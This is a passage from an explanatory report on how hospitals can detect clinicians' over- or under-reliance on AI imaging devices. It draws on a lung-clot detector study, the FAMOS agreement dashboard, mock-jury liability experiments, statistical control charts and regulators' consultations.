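Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is not independent. They consider it implausible that a missing flag would dissuade a radiologist from reporting a clot they had identified. That may be true, but a missing flag could also keep a radiologist from noticing the clot. In Taib and colleagues' breast screening experiment, readers found far fewer cancers when the AI had not marked them.

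Outcomes can mislead too, because clinicians' responses affect them. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses clinicians who trust an algorithm and so more often follow up the patients it rates as high-risk. The hospital then has more results for those patients than for others. If treatment prevents the predicted illness, a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

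### Why rejections might fall

The fall in rejections of the clot detector's flags could mean that under-reliance was ending or that over-reliance was beginning, depending on how many flags were correct. Radiologists accepted 70% of flags in the first year and 88% later. If 88% were correct throughout, then by the agreement bound radiologists wrongly rejected at least 18 of every 100 flags in the first year, and the later decisions could all have been right. If only 70% were correct throughout, the first-year decisions could all have been right, and radiologists later wrongly accepted at least 18 of every 100 flags.

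Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention automation bias, learning, and institutional incentives to avoid missed diagnoses and liability as possible reasons for fewer rejections. Changes in patients, software or staff could also reduce them. Each explanation predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Radiologists make more mistakes on scans where the device is wrong, and make fewer of them if it is switched off |
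| Justified learning | Decisions on flagged scans become more accurate, especially among radiologists who find out what happened to their patients |
| Legal or institutional pressure | Signed reports move towards the flags, but radiologists' private judgements do not; the change may follow a new policy or a lawsuit |
| Different patients or better software | A larger share of flags is correct, and radiologists respond to a fixed set of old scans and outputs as they did before |
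| Staff turnover | The department's rate changes, but individual radiologists' rates do not |

A radiologist who learns how reliable a device's flags are may accept some additional false ones. After finding that 95% of flags are right, the radiologist might reasonably stop rejecting the doubtful ones, a few of which will be false. Unlike automation bias, this change improves the radiologist's decisions overall.

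The rate of diagnosis gives one clue without a reference standard. If the 18-point rise in acceptance had come entirely from accepting false flags, radiologists would have wrongly diagnosed a clot in nearly 2% of all scans. Yet they diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the device and 10.3% afterwards. This is some evidence against a large rise in false diagnoses, although a change in patients could have hidden one. Emergency departments supplied 56% of scans before the device and 75% afterwards.

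A steady diagnosis rate would also suggest that the device itself changed. If radiologists kept reporting clots in about 10% of all scans and 2% of unflagged ones while accepting more flags, the share of scans the device flagged must have fallen from roughly 12% to 9.5%. A hospital can check this by counting each year's flags in its device log. During this study, the vendor improved the interface but left the core functions unchanged. The graph of rejections counts years from the first rollout in 2019, but four of its seven sites joined between July 2020 and July 2022, so the later points include hospitals that the earlier ones don't.

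A shift towards emergency patients doesn't seem to explain the fall, which also appeared in emergency scans alone. Radiologists rejected similar shares of flags on emergency scans (15.9%) and other scans (17.2%).

Mortality is too crude a measure to settle the question. The paper describes it as roughly unchanged, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would explain. The period with the device included the COVID-19 pandemic, so the rise is not evidence that reliance on AI harmed anyone, but the mortality data can't rule out harm either.

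### Whether juries punish disagreement

Radiologists may accept a flag they doubt for fear of being sued if they reject it and it proves right. Several experiments with mock jurors suggest this fear is reasonable. One appeared in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a fictional patient who arrives at an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flags bleeding in the brain, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient then receives a blood thinner and suffers irreversible brain damage.

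The researchers randomly gave 282 participants one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already on view, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then again with it, and 74 of 140 participants (52.9%) found a failure. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the workflow. The experiment does not show whether jurors responded to the second reading or to the independent first judgement.

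An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, varied what the AI had found. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered a missed brain bleed and a missed lung abnormality. For the bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, and half did when the AI had also missed it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, and 78.7% did when the AI had found the lung cancer that the radiologist missed.

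When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants acting as jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. A hospital that measures its device's error rates might therefore help its patients and also its radiologists if they are sued.

These results give radiologists an incentive to accept flags, but they don't show that radiologists act on it. Reading a short case is very different from sitting through a trial with lawyers and expert witnesses, and Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents. The lung-clot rejections also fell years before these experiments appeared, although radiologists may already have had the same worry. The American Medical Association takes this worry seriously, and in November 2026 it called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm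 patients.

The legal incentive also depends on what the AI recommends. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about cases in which an AI gave a physician treatment advice and the patient was harmed. Accepting the advice protected the physician when the AI recommended standard care, but rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care gave no similar protection.

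Doctors can also fear liability for following AI. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that uncritical reliance on AI could count as negligence. One also worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation could affect their liability. In the theoretical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), physicians may underuse AI when liability is moderate and overuse it when liability is high.

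*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) directly tested how responsibility affects doctors. In the experiment, 96 Chinese physicians each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answers. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference to their accuracy (59.6%, against 59.2% in the control group). Accuracy was 49.6% when physician and developer shared responsibility equally, and 71.7% when physicians were reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI. Both of these arrangements made physicians agree with the AI more and revise more of their answers.

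Each group had only 24 physicians, and the drop under equal responsibility could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Still, as agreement rose, decisions became much better in one group and possibly worse in the other. A hospital that recorded only agreement would have seen the same change in both groups.

Defensive medicine might show up in the records as extra scans. In the lung-clot study, the share of scans that were repeats within 30 days rose from 3.6% to 5.3% after the device was introduced. But the share of patients who had a repeat scan within 30 days hardly changed (5.0% before and 5.3% after), so this is weak evidence of defensive medicine.

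### Reading a random sample again

The most direct way to find out whether clinicians are accepting wrong outputs is to have experts reread a random sample of cases without seeing the AI output or the original report. Their readings provide an independent standard for checking both. If the sample covers several years, the rereading also shows whether the share of correct flags has changed, which helps distinguish an improvement in the software from a change in the radiologists. Rereading does not show whether the AI caused a mistake.

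Rereading only the cases in which clinician and device disagreed saves hospitals effort, but it misses the errors they shared, so clinicians who defer more to the device look better. Suppose two radiologists each receive 100 flags from a device, of which 10 are false. The first rejects 8 of the false flags and 2 true ones. The second accepts everything. A reviewer who checks only disagreements will find 2 mistakes by the first radiologist and none by the second. The first actually made 4 mistakes, including the 2 false flags they accepted, and the second made 10.

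The same problem affects systems that use AI to look for findings missing from signed reports, the approach evaluated in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*. These systems can catch findings that the radiologist missed and the AI detected, but not findings that both missed.

In the lung-clot study, the radiologist and the device disagreed on only 3.3% of scans. The rest included about 4,800 flags that the radiologist accepted and 47,300 clear scans, in which neither found a clot. A sample of 200 accepted flags would give a useful estimate of how many were false. Estimating the rate of missed clots in the clear scans would take a much larger sample. If experts reread 300 of them and found no missed clots, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 470 missed clots. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would have to reread about 3,000 clear scans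 without finding a missed clot.

At five minutes each, rereading 3,000 clear scans and 200 each of the accepted flags, rejected flags and overridden negatives would take one expert 300 hours. One expert may not be enough, because radiologists often disagree about subtle clots. Mansuri and colleagues gave this as a reason for not rereading even the disagreements in their study, which they thought would require a consensus of several readers.

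The main ethical difficulty is what to do about mistakes. An expert who finds a missed clot has to be able to alert the patient's doctor, so the hospital needs a way to identify the patient and should reread scans within days rather than months. It also needs a rule for telling patients about errors they can no longer act on.

### Recording the first judgement

First judgements show which decisions the AI output changed, and they can also help to detect legal pressure. If clinicians were under such pressure, their first judgements would stay the same over the years while their signed reports moved closer to the AI's flags.

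But recording these judgements changes how people use the AI. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI output immediately, and eight had to give a provisional answer first. The radiologists who answered first reported 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% in the other group, and revised only about 5% of their answers that differed from the AI's.

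For the findings on which experts were expected to agree most, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. These differences are small and uncertain, but they suggest that answering first may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

The effect on reading time is also uncertain. Michael Bernstein, the lead researcher on the mock-jury experiments, said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that he expects reading a scan twice to take longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no measurable increase, with median times of 139 seconds for those who answered first and 152 seconds for the others. However, individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate increase.

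For urgent conditions, hiding a flag until the radiologist has given an answer could delay treatment. The device can still move the scan to the top of the queue, though the scan's position may then reveal the flag. In the lung-clot study this would rarely have been a problem, because radiologists had usually opened the scan before the alert arrived, and the software could have held back the alert until they entered a provisional answer. Some radiologists may object to a permanent record showing that they changed an answer that was right at first.

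### Withholding the output at random

The clearest way to establish that AI output changes decisions is to show it for some cases and withhold it for others, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) develops a statistical method for such experiments, in which a person makes every final decision. The device runs even on cases where its output is withheld, as Penda's did when its warnings were hidden, so analysts know what it would have shown.

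If radiologists report more nonexistent clots when they see a false flag than when the software hides it, the flag is causing over-reliance. If they find more real clots when they see a true flag, it is helping them. Because the software shows or hides its output at random, differences between patients can't explain the result. Repeating the comparison each year would show whether either effect was growing. Independent readers still need to reread the scans to determine which flags were true.

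Such a trial would be slow because false flags are rare. A hospital with 1,200 scans a month might get about 1,500 flags a year. If 10% are false and the software withholds a fifth of all outputs, the analyst will have only about 30 hidden false flags to compare with 120 visible ones. Withholding half of the outputs would make the comparison more precise but leave more patients without the device's help.

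This is the hardest design to justify ethically if the device is known to help. It is easier to justify when the device is new, its benefit is uncertain, or the hospital could not yet give everyone access anyway. A compromise is to reveal the hidden output immediately after the radiologist signs a preliminary report, so that they can correct a missed clot before the patient goes home. The screen must also show clearly that the output is hidden, or a radiologist may take the absence of a flag to mean the device found nothing.

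### Comparing radiologists with similar patients

Some hospitals already assign cases almost at random, for example by sending each emergency scan to whichever radiologist is free. If Dr J rejects 25% of the AI's flags and Dr K rejects 5%, and their patients are alike, the difference probably comes from how the doctors work. Their patients' outcomes may show which rejection rate is closer to right. If Dr J's flagged patients return with clots more often than Dr K's, Dr J may be rejecting true flags. If Dr K's patients receive more blood thinners and bleed more but don't have fewer clots later, Dr K may be accepting false flags.

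Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the device's effects using the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists and the device's staggered introduction across sites. Comparison with sites that did not yet have the device helps to separate its effects from changes that affected every site, such as the pandemic. They collected data on 60 patient characteristics and 37 categories of other illness to check that different radiologists had similar patients.

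This design needs no change to care and little extra work by clinicians, so it raises fewer ethical concerns than withholding outputs. But it relies on assumptions that may be wrong. A department may send difficult scans to its specialists, and a device that reorders the queue can change who reads the flagged ones. Dr J may also have reported fewer clots than Dr K before the device arrived, so the analyst should compare each doctor with their own earlier record. Even then, the method works better for groups of radiologists than for individuals, because few patients have a later outcome that shows who was right.

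### Test cases with known answers

A hospital can also repeat the kind of experiment described earlier, giving its own radiologists old scans with established diagnoses and a mixture of right and wrong AI outputs. If it uses the same scans and outputs every year and radiologists accept more of the false flags in the third year than in the first, neither different patients nor better software can be the reason. Testing the same radiologists each time also rules out staff turnover.

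To find out whether the AI caused the mistakes, a department should have radiologists read equivalent cases with and without its output. Bernstein recommends a similar design, in which several radiologists read the same cases under different arrangements, but warns that it takes a lot of time and money. Experts have to establish the diagnoses, and the department needs enough different cases that radiologists don't remember the answers.

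People may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Hiding the test scans among real ones would make the results more realistic, but it would also take attention away from patients and deceive staff. A fictitious scan could lead to treatment if its report reached a real patient's record. Staff should at least know that such tests take place, and the software must stop the reports from leaving the radiology department. Separate, announced sessions are safer, but they can't show how often a tired radiologist accepts a false flag during a night shift.

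## Setting thresholds and responding to a warning

Rereading scans, withholding outputs and running test sessions take too much expert time for a hospital to do continuously. It can instead track a figure that software calculates daily, such as how often clinicians agree with the AI, and call in experts when it changes. The hospital has to decide how large a change counts as a warning and how to respond to one.

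### The FAMOS dashboard

Newton's Tree, a British company whose platform lets hospitals run AI products from different makers, has built a dashboard for this purpose called the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS). "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own data and shares only anonymous totals. FAMOS took part in the pilot phase of the AI Airlock, which ended in March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), it tracks three things:

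- **Data input quality:** whether incoming images look unusual, for example because the patient was wearing jewellery or lying at an odd angle.
- **AI inference values:** what the AI reports over time. A change may come from the AI, the scanners or the patients.
- **AI/human agreement:** how often clinicians agree with the output.

*Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, a description on the UK government's website, treats a rising agreement rate as a sign of automation bias. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which covers a March 2025 workshop, more cautiously describes the rate as a proxy that can help find patterns of behaviour but cannot determine who was right. It adds that the dashboard cannot establish whether an error has occurred.

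### Results from eight readers

At the time of the pilot, FAMOS was on trial at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, September 2026) reports the full results. The trial simulated routine use with old chest X-rays. Four readers at each site judged 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months. They saw the output of one of two commercial products and had to accept or reject all of its findings together, so a single wrong finding was enough reason to reject them all.

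At Leeds, agreement started at about 72% and showed no upward trend. At Glasgow it rose (p = 0.020), from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth in the fitted model. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that, without a reference standard, they cannot tell automation bias from readers learning to trust the AI appropriately.

Other accounts of the same trial make stronger claims. The MHRA pilot report, which drew on interim results, describes a pattern of over-reliance at one site and lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and inexperience as contributing factors. Haris Shuaib, who runs Newton's Tree and co-wrote the paper, states in Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* that clinicians at one site accepted AI outputs without sufficient scrutiny. The data do not support either claim, because nobody checked whether the accepted outputs were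 right. The causes are uncertain too. Glasgow's readers were trainees who did some sessions at night or in the early morning, while most of the Leeds readers were experienced radiographers working normal hours, so the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of working hours.

Even the rise at Glasgow is less certain than its p-value suggests. The statistical model gave each reader a separate starting level of agreement but fitted the same trend to all four, although one reader's agreement climbed, another's fell, and the other two showed no sustained rise. No reader's agreement crossed the limits that Luis and colleagues had set for chance variation.

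### How large a change should count

Participants in the March 2025 workshop discussed when a change should lead to action. One proposal was to set a standard and have the manufacturer investigate significant deviations from it, such as 5%. Another was to set a lower threshold that triggers closer monitoring and a higher one that triggers intervention. Some participants feared that very low thresholds would prompt frequent updates to the AI, which might make its performance drift. The group also thought that a warning should come early enough to prevent or limit harm.

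Participants suggested that each site set its own limits, in line with the risk-management standard ISO 14971, which advises against universal ones. The statistics also favour local limits. The amount by which an agreement rate varies through chance alone depends on the rate and the number of cases:

standard error = √[agreement rate × (1 − agreement rate) ÷ number of cases]

Suppose a department receives 200 flags a month and its radiologists normally accept 84% of them, as in the lung-clot study. The standard error of the monthly acceptance rate is 2.6 percentage points. A shift of at least 5 points, or about 1.9 standard errors, would occur by chance in roughly one month in twenty. For one radiologist with 20 flags a month, the standard error is 8.2 points. A single flag changes that radiologist's rate by 5 points, and chance alone produces a shift at least that large in more than half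 of all months.

| What the analyst monitors | Usual agreement | Cases a month | Standard error | A 5-point shift, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist's flags | 84% | 20 | 8.2 points | 0.6 |
| A department's flags | 84% | 200 | 2.6 points | 1.9 |
| The same department's unflagged scans | 98% | 1,700 | 0.34 points | 15 |
| A manufacturer's flags from 100 such departments | 84% | 20,000 | 0.26 points | 19 |

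A universal 5% limit would therefore raise constant false alarms about individuals and miss large changes in how a department handles unflagged scans. The manufacturer, by contrast, could detect a shift of half a point, even though that is only one flag a month in each department. The second phase of the AI Airlock found that a statistically significant change may not be clinically important, and the MHRA concluded that thresholds should be both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable.

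A hospital can judge the clinical importance of a rise in agreement by converting the percentage into a number of patients. A 5-point rise means the department accepts ten more flags a month. If those flags are all false, ten more patients a month may receive blood thinners they don't need. The department might reasonably want to know about a smaller rise, but it would have to combine several months of data to detect one.

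*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for UK hospital departments from the Royal College of Radiologists, gives another example, in which disagreement over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The department could then review the affected cases and monitor all such detections more closely until it understands the cause. If each audit covered 100 cases, a rise from 3 disagreements to 8 could easily be chance (1.6 standard errors), but with 300 cases, a rise from 9 to 24 probably would not be (2.7 standard errors). The College leaves sample sizes and thresholds to local governance meetings.

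If the 84% baseline comes from the device's first months in use, it already includes any influence the AI had on the radiologists. The College describes audits that begin in shadow mode, in which the AI runs but clinicians can't see its results. The agreement rate in that period is how often clinicians reach the AI's answer independently. If the rate is 78% in shadow mode and 84% afterwards, the AI may have influenced about 6 decisions in every 100 flags.

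### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots each month's rate around the baseline, with limits that show how far the rate usually varies by chance. Analysts often draw inner limits at two standard errors and outer limits at three. This suits the workshop's idea of one level for closer monitoring and another for intervention. For the department with 200 flags, the inner limits are about 79% and 89%, and the outer limits are about 76% and 92%.

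If nothing changes, the monthly agreement rate will fall outside the outer limits only about once in 370 months. But they are slow to reveal a moderate change. If average agreement rises to 89% and stays there, the monthly rate will exceed 92% in only about one month in ten, so the department would wait nine or ten months on average for the warning.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small departures in the same direction. To look for a 5-point rise, the analyst takes each month's excess over 84%, subtracts an allowance of 2.5 points for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. In this example, a total above 7 triggers a warning.

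| Month | Agreement | Excess over 84%, minus 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 89% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 88.5% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 88.5% | 2.0 | 8.0 (warning) |

None of these months would fall outside even the inner limits of the control chart. With these settings, the CUSUM detects a lasting 5-point rise after three or four months on average and raises no more false alarms than the outer limits do. By then the radiologists will have accepted about 35 more flags than they would have at the old rate. A second running total, which adds up shortfalls in the same way, detects a fall.

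Luis and colleagues used a simpler version for each reader, adding up how far each decision departed from the baseline rate. For the AI's own outputs, they predicted from a patient's age and sex how likely the AI was to report each finding, then accumulated evidence that the odds had doubled or halved. They set the limits by simulating 5,000 runs of a stable AI and choosing a value that only about 5% of the runs would cross by chance. A hospital could use the same method to monitor agreement, with predictions that also account for how difficult each case is.

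The more charts a hospital monitors, the more false warnings it gets. If each of thirty charts has a one-in-twenty chance of a false warning each month, together they will produce one or two a month. With limits at three standard errors, they would produce about one a year. Luis and colleagues drew a separate chart for every finding, product and direction of change without adjusting for the number of charts, and accept that some of their signals may be due to chance.

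### Estimates for individual clinicians

The MHRA pilot report warns that site totals can hide individual patterns, and that one reader could be driving a whole site's trend. But a month of one clinician's decisions is too little to judge them by. A compromise is to pool information across clinicians, so that each person's estimate combines their own rate with the department's:

weight on own rate = variance between clinicians ÷ (variance between clinicians + squared standard error)

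Suppose radiologists' true acceptance rates vary around 84% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Dr L accepts 19 of 20 flags and Dr M accepts 190 of 200, so both accept 95%. Pooling gives Dr L's own rate a weight of 0.27, for an estimate of 87%, and Dr M's a weight of 0.79, for an estimate of 93%. Dr L's high rate is probably mostly luck. Dr M does seem to accept more flags than most colleagues, but may be right to do so.

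Pooling works only if the hospital knows roughly how much its clinicians differ, and a handful of clinicians is too few to estimate this. Luis and colleagues fitted a model that also pools information across readers. With four readers at Glasgow, they estimated the variance between readers at 0.144 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.811.

### Rises, falls and steady rates

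FAMOS looks for automation bias in rising agreement, while the College's example concerns rising disagreement. A hospital needs to watch for both, because clinicians may be accepting more false flags or rejecting more true ones. Either change can also be an improvement, since agreement rises when clinicians stop rejecting true flags and falls when they learn to recognise false ones.

A steady agreement rate can be worse than a falling one. Suppose the share of flags that are correct falls from 84% to 70% after a hospital buys new scanners, and the radiologists go on accepting 84% of flags. By the agreement bound, at least 14 of every 100 flags are now false flags that a radiologist accepted. The hospital cannot detect this from agreement alone, so it still has to check a sample of flags against a reference standard from time to time.

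Agreement can also change because the mix of cases changes, even if the clinicians and the device do not. Suppose radiologists accept 96% of flags on clear scans and 60% on doubtful ones. If a third of flags are on doubtful scans, overall agreement is 84%. If that share falls to a fifth and the acceptance rates stay the same, overall agreement rises to 89%. Luis and colleagues did not separate easy cases from hard ones, and they acknowledge that difficulty may have affected their results.

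Analysts should therefore split the figures in at least four ways:

- **By AI output.** Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the device flagged 10.66% of scans. At that rate, a 10-point rise in agreement with flags would raise overall agreement by only about 1 point.
- **By site.** The Glasgow images formed four distinct clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals.
- **By software version,** for both the AI and the scanners that supply its images.
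- **By case difficulty,** which the analyst can approximate with the AI's score or an expert's rating.

Splitting the data makes the estimate for each group less precise. If the department divides its 200 flags into four equal groups, the standard error in each is 5.2 points. It makes sense to examine splits over longer periods and to choose a few in advance, because someone who tries every possible split after a warning will usually find one that seems to explain it.

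### From a warning to a response

When a warning arrives, the hospital should start with the explanations that are quickest to check and blame nobody.

A new report template, a failed link between two systems or a backlog of unsigned reports can change the agreement rate, so the analyst can check the data by comparing the numbers of flags, reports and unmatched cases with those of earlier months. If a chart takes three or four months to show a change, the hospital has to keep the underlying data for longer than that to make this check possible. In the FAMOS study, the system kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted Glasgow's data too late to analyse two of the three metrics.

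**Checking the device.** The College describes a breast screening site that upgraded the software of its mammography system. The new images differed in contrast and processing, so the AI's recall rate tripled and it flagged nearly half of all examinations. Recalibrating the AI's threshold solved the problem. If readers had rejected most of the extra flags, agreement would have fallen sharply even though their trust had not changed. At another site, the AI itself was updated. On scans analysed by both versions, the two gave different lung nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Running the old and new versions on the same scans is a quick test that needs no reference standard.

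On PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, a breach of the monitoring limits leads to revalidation in silent mode, also called shadow mode. If revalidation does not resolve the problem, the hospital returns to an earlier state, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026).

If the data and the device are in order, experts should reread a random sample of scans, as described earlier. In the College's simple audit, a reviewer checks every flag against the image, including flags the radiologist accepted. In its more detailed audit, software compares the AI's findings with the text of the reports, and experts review only the mismatches. The detailed audit can't explain a rise in agreement because it misses false flags that the radiologist accepted.

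Rereading all 400 flags from the month before the change and the month after it takes 33 hours at five minutes each. If the number of accepted false flags rose from 8 to 18, the difference would be about two standard errors, which is just enough to suggest that over-reliance had increased.

**Talking to users.** Clinicians may know things that no system records, such as a consultant's new advice or a rumour that the device misses small clots. The analyst should ask them about staffing and working hours as well as their opinions of the software. Shuaib's account and the pilot report both treat the Glasgow trend as a problem of scrutiny, but the readers there might have explained that they had learned which findings the AI reports well.

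**One response is to change training, the interface or the way staff use the device.** The College recommends that clinicians practise overriding wrong outputs in a simulated or offline setting and learn where the device tends to fail. This suits clinicians who misunderstand the device, but it is unlikely to help much if they accept false flags because the screen hides the evidence or because too few clinicians work at night.

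In an illustrative case from the College, an emergency department uses AI to move abnormal head scans up the queue. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours for a report because the tool does not cover children. The radiographer notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming that the AI will prioritise the scan. The department then changes how it uses the tool, keeping it for adults and moving every child's head scan to the top of the list. This protects children even if staff forget the tool's limits.

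If the risk is serious, the hospital may have to suspend the device before it has finished investigating. Participants in the February 2026 Airlock workshop thought it might be necessary to return to an earlier version of a system or to working without AI. But according to the MHRA account of that workshop, going back to work without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and routines have changed. A hospital should therefore check whether it can still work without the device before it has to suspend it.

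Whoever receives the warning must also be able to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective intervention requires both enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to address it. A radiologist can correct one report but usually can't change the device's threshold or the night rota.

### Acceptance without checking

Charts of clinicians' agreement with the AI weight every case equally, although accepting a wrong output does far more harm in some cases than in others. Angioni and Di Bello (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, propose that hospitals also review high-risk cases in which the clinician did not override the AI, especially when its output was fluent and assertive or matched what the clinician already believed.

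A hospital could measure part of this from its logs:

unverified acceptance rate = accepted high-risk outputs whose evidence the clinician did not open ÷ all accepted high-risk outputs

Very short review times or drafts signed without edits could supplement this rate. Angioni and Di Bello call such signs "red flags", meaning reasons to check a case, and distinguish them from actual events, which they divide into four levels.

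| Level | What has happened | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | A clinician accepts a fluent output without an independent hypothesis | A brief prompt, independent verification or escalation |
| I | The AI distorts the clinician's reasoning slightly, and the clinician soon notices | Local note and feedback |
| II | The AI changes a decision, but someone corrects it before anyone carries it out | Internal report and case audit |
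| III | The AI contributes to an error or omission that affects or could affect the patient | Incident report and review by several professions |
| IV | A team comes to depend on the AI, or makes more unverified decisions | Retraining, restrictions on use or redesign |

Most of these levels depend on what the clinician was thinking, which ordinary logs don't record. Angioni and Di Bello therefore suggest asking clinicians for a brief first judgement before the software reveals its output, in high-risk cases and a random sample of others. Clinicians could skip the question immediately by giving a reason. A department with 200 flags a month that asked about one in ten would collect 240 first judgements a year. If a fifth of them differed from the AI's output, there would be 48 disagreements, enough for a rough departmental estimate but not for judging individuals.

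The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet validated its levels or measures. The paper warns against using the proposal to discipline staff. It also recognises that the prompts could cause delay, or that clinicians might come to complete them without thinking.

### Whether corrective measures work

There is little evidence that a hospital has detected misplaced reliance and then corrected it. Luis and colleagues did not evaluate corrective action. In the Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust article, Shuaib writes that the finding of automation bias helps guide training and workflow changes, but he reports no results from such changes.

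The strongest example from routine care comes from Penda Health, where clinicians left fewer red warnings unresolved after the company improved its tool, coached them and gave them feedback. A comparison with clinicians whose warnings stayed hidden makes it likely that these measures worked, but it can't show which ones mattered because the measures overlapped.

The evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments with written cases. The cues that Qazi and colleagues tested, including traffic-light ratings of the model's advice, raised physicians' scores. This suggests that an interface can protect people from bad advice, but the trial did not test whether the cues would help clinicians who had already stopped checking. In *From Confidence to Checking*, Farahmandazad and Yoo (2026) propose an experiment on two other features: explanations, and "cognitive forcing functions" that make users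 stop and think before they accept an output. They expect the two features to affect different stages of a clinician's reasoning, but the experiment has no results yet.

A hospital that tests its own remedy can easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the remedy. Suppose 20 radiologists each receive 20 flags a month and would each accept 84% of them in the long run. In any month, about three of the radiologists will accept at least 19 of their 20 flags by chance. If the hospital retrains those three, their average acceptance rate will probably return to about 84% the next month, and the training will seem to have worked even if it had no effect.

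To avoid this, the hospital can give the training or the new interface to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians first and compare them with the rest. It should count accepted false flags and rejected true flags separately, because training that lowers agreement from 89% to 84% has done harm if the additional flags clinicians reject are true.

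## Who must monitor, and what may be recorded about clinicians

Most hospitals that track how their clinicians respond to AI do so by choice. Manufacturers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom must monitor their devices for problems after sale, but the rules don't prescribe any measure of clinicians' reliance. Regulators are considering stricter monitoring. Manufacturers would rather keep to their existing quality systems, while hospitals think monitoring is the manufacturers' job. Clinicians also have a stake, because records that show over-reliance on a device can identify the clinicians involved.

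### The FDA's questions and the replies

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) invited manufacturers, hospitals and the public to describe how they measure the performance of AI devices in practice. The agency asked which data they use, such as device logs, and what prompts them to look more closely. It also asked how users' interactions with a device affect its performance over time, and which design features, training or communication keep its use safe.

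None of the questions mentions over-reliance. A device can stay accurate while clinicians stop checking its output, so a manufacturer could answer most of the questions without finding out whether clinicians had stopped checking. The request also created no duty, because the FDA stated that it was not guidance and proposed no policy. The agency's 2026 guidance documents on decision support and human factors, described earlier, deal mainly with which software counts as a device and how manufacturers design and test it.

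More than 100 comments arrived, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that existing quality-system rules cover surveillance after sale and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances, and suggested that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need it.

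The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to require manufacturers to monitor their AI devices, with requirements ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on the risk. It pointed out that some hospitals, especially rural ones, may not have the staff to monitor AI themselves. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

The argument about locked models is weak when applied to reliance, because clinicians' reliance on a device can change even if its software doesn't. In the lung-clot study, radiologists rejected far fewer flags over time, although the vendor had not changed the device's core functions. The hospitals have a good case about resources, but they hold most of the evidence about what happened to the patients. Their association also asked the FDA to focus on diagnosis and treatment rather than on clinical decision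 support. That could exclude tools like Penda's AI Consult, whose correct warnings clinicians often disregarded.

Patients asked for openness and for measures that reflect their experience. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, listed extra visits, extra tests and confusion about changes of plan among the effects of a device's errors. A hospital could count some of these from its own records, but a manufacturer usually could not.

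### What EU law requires, and from when

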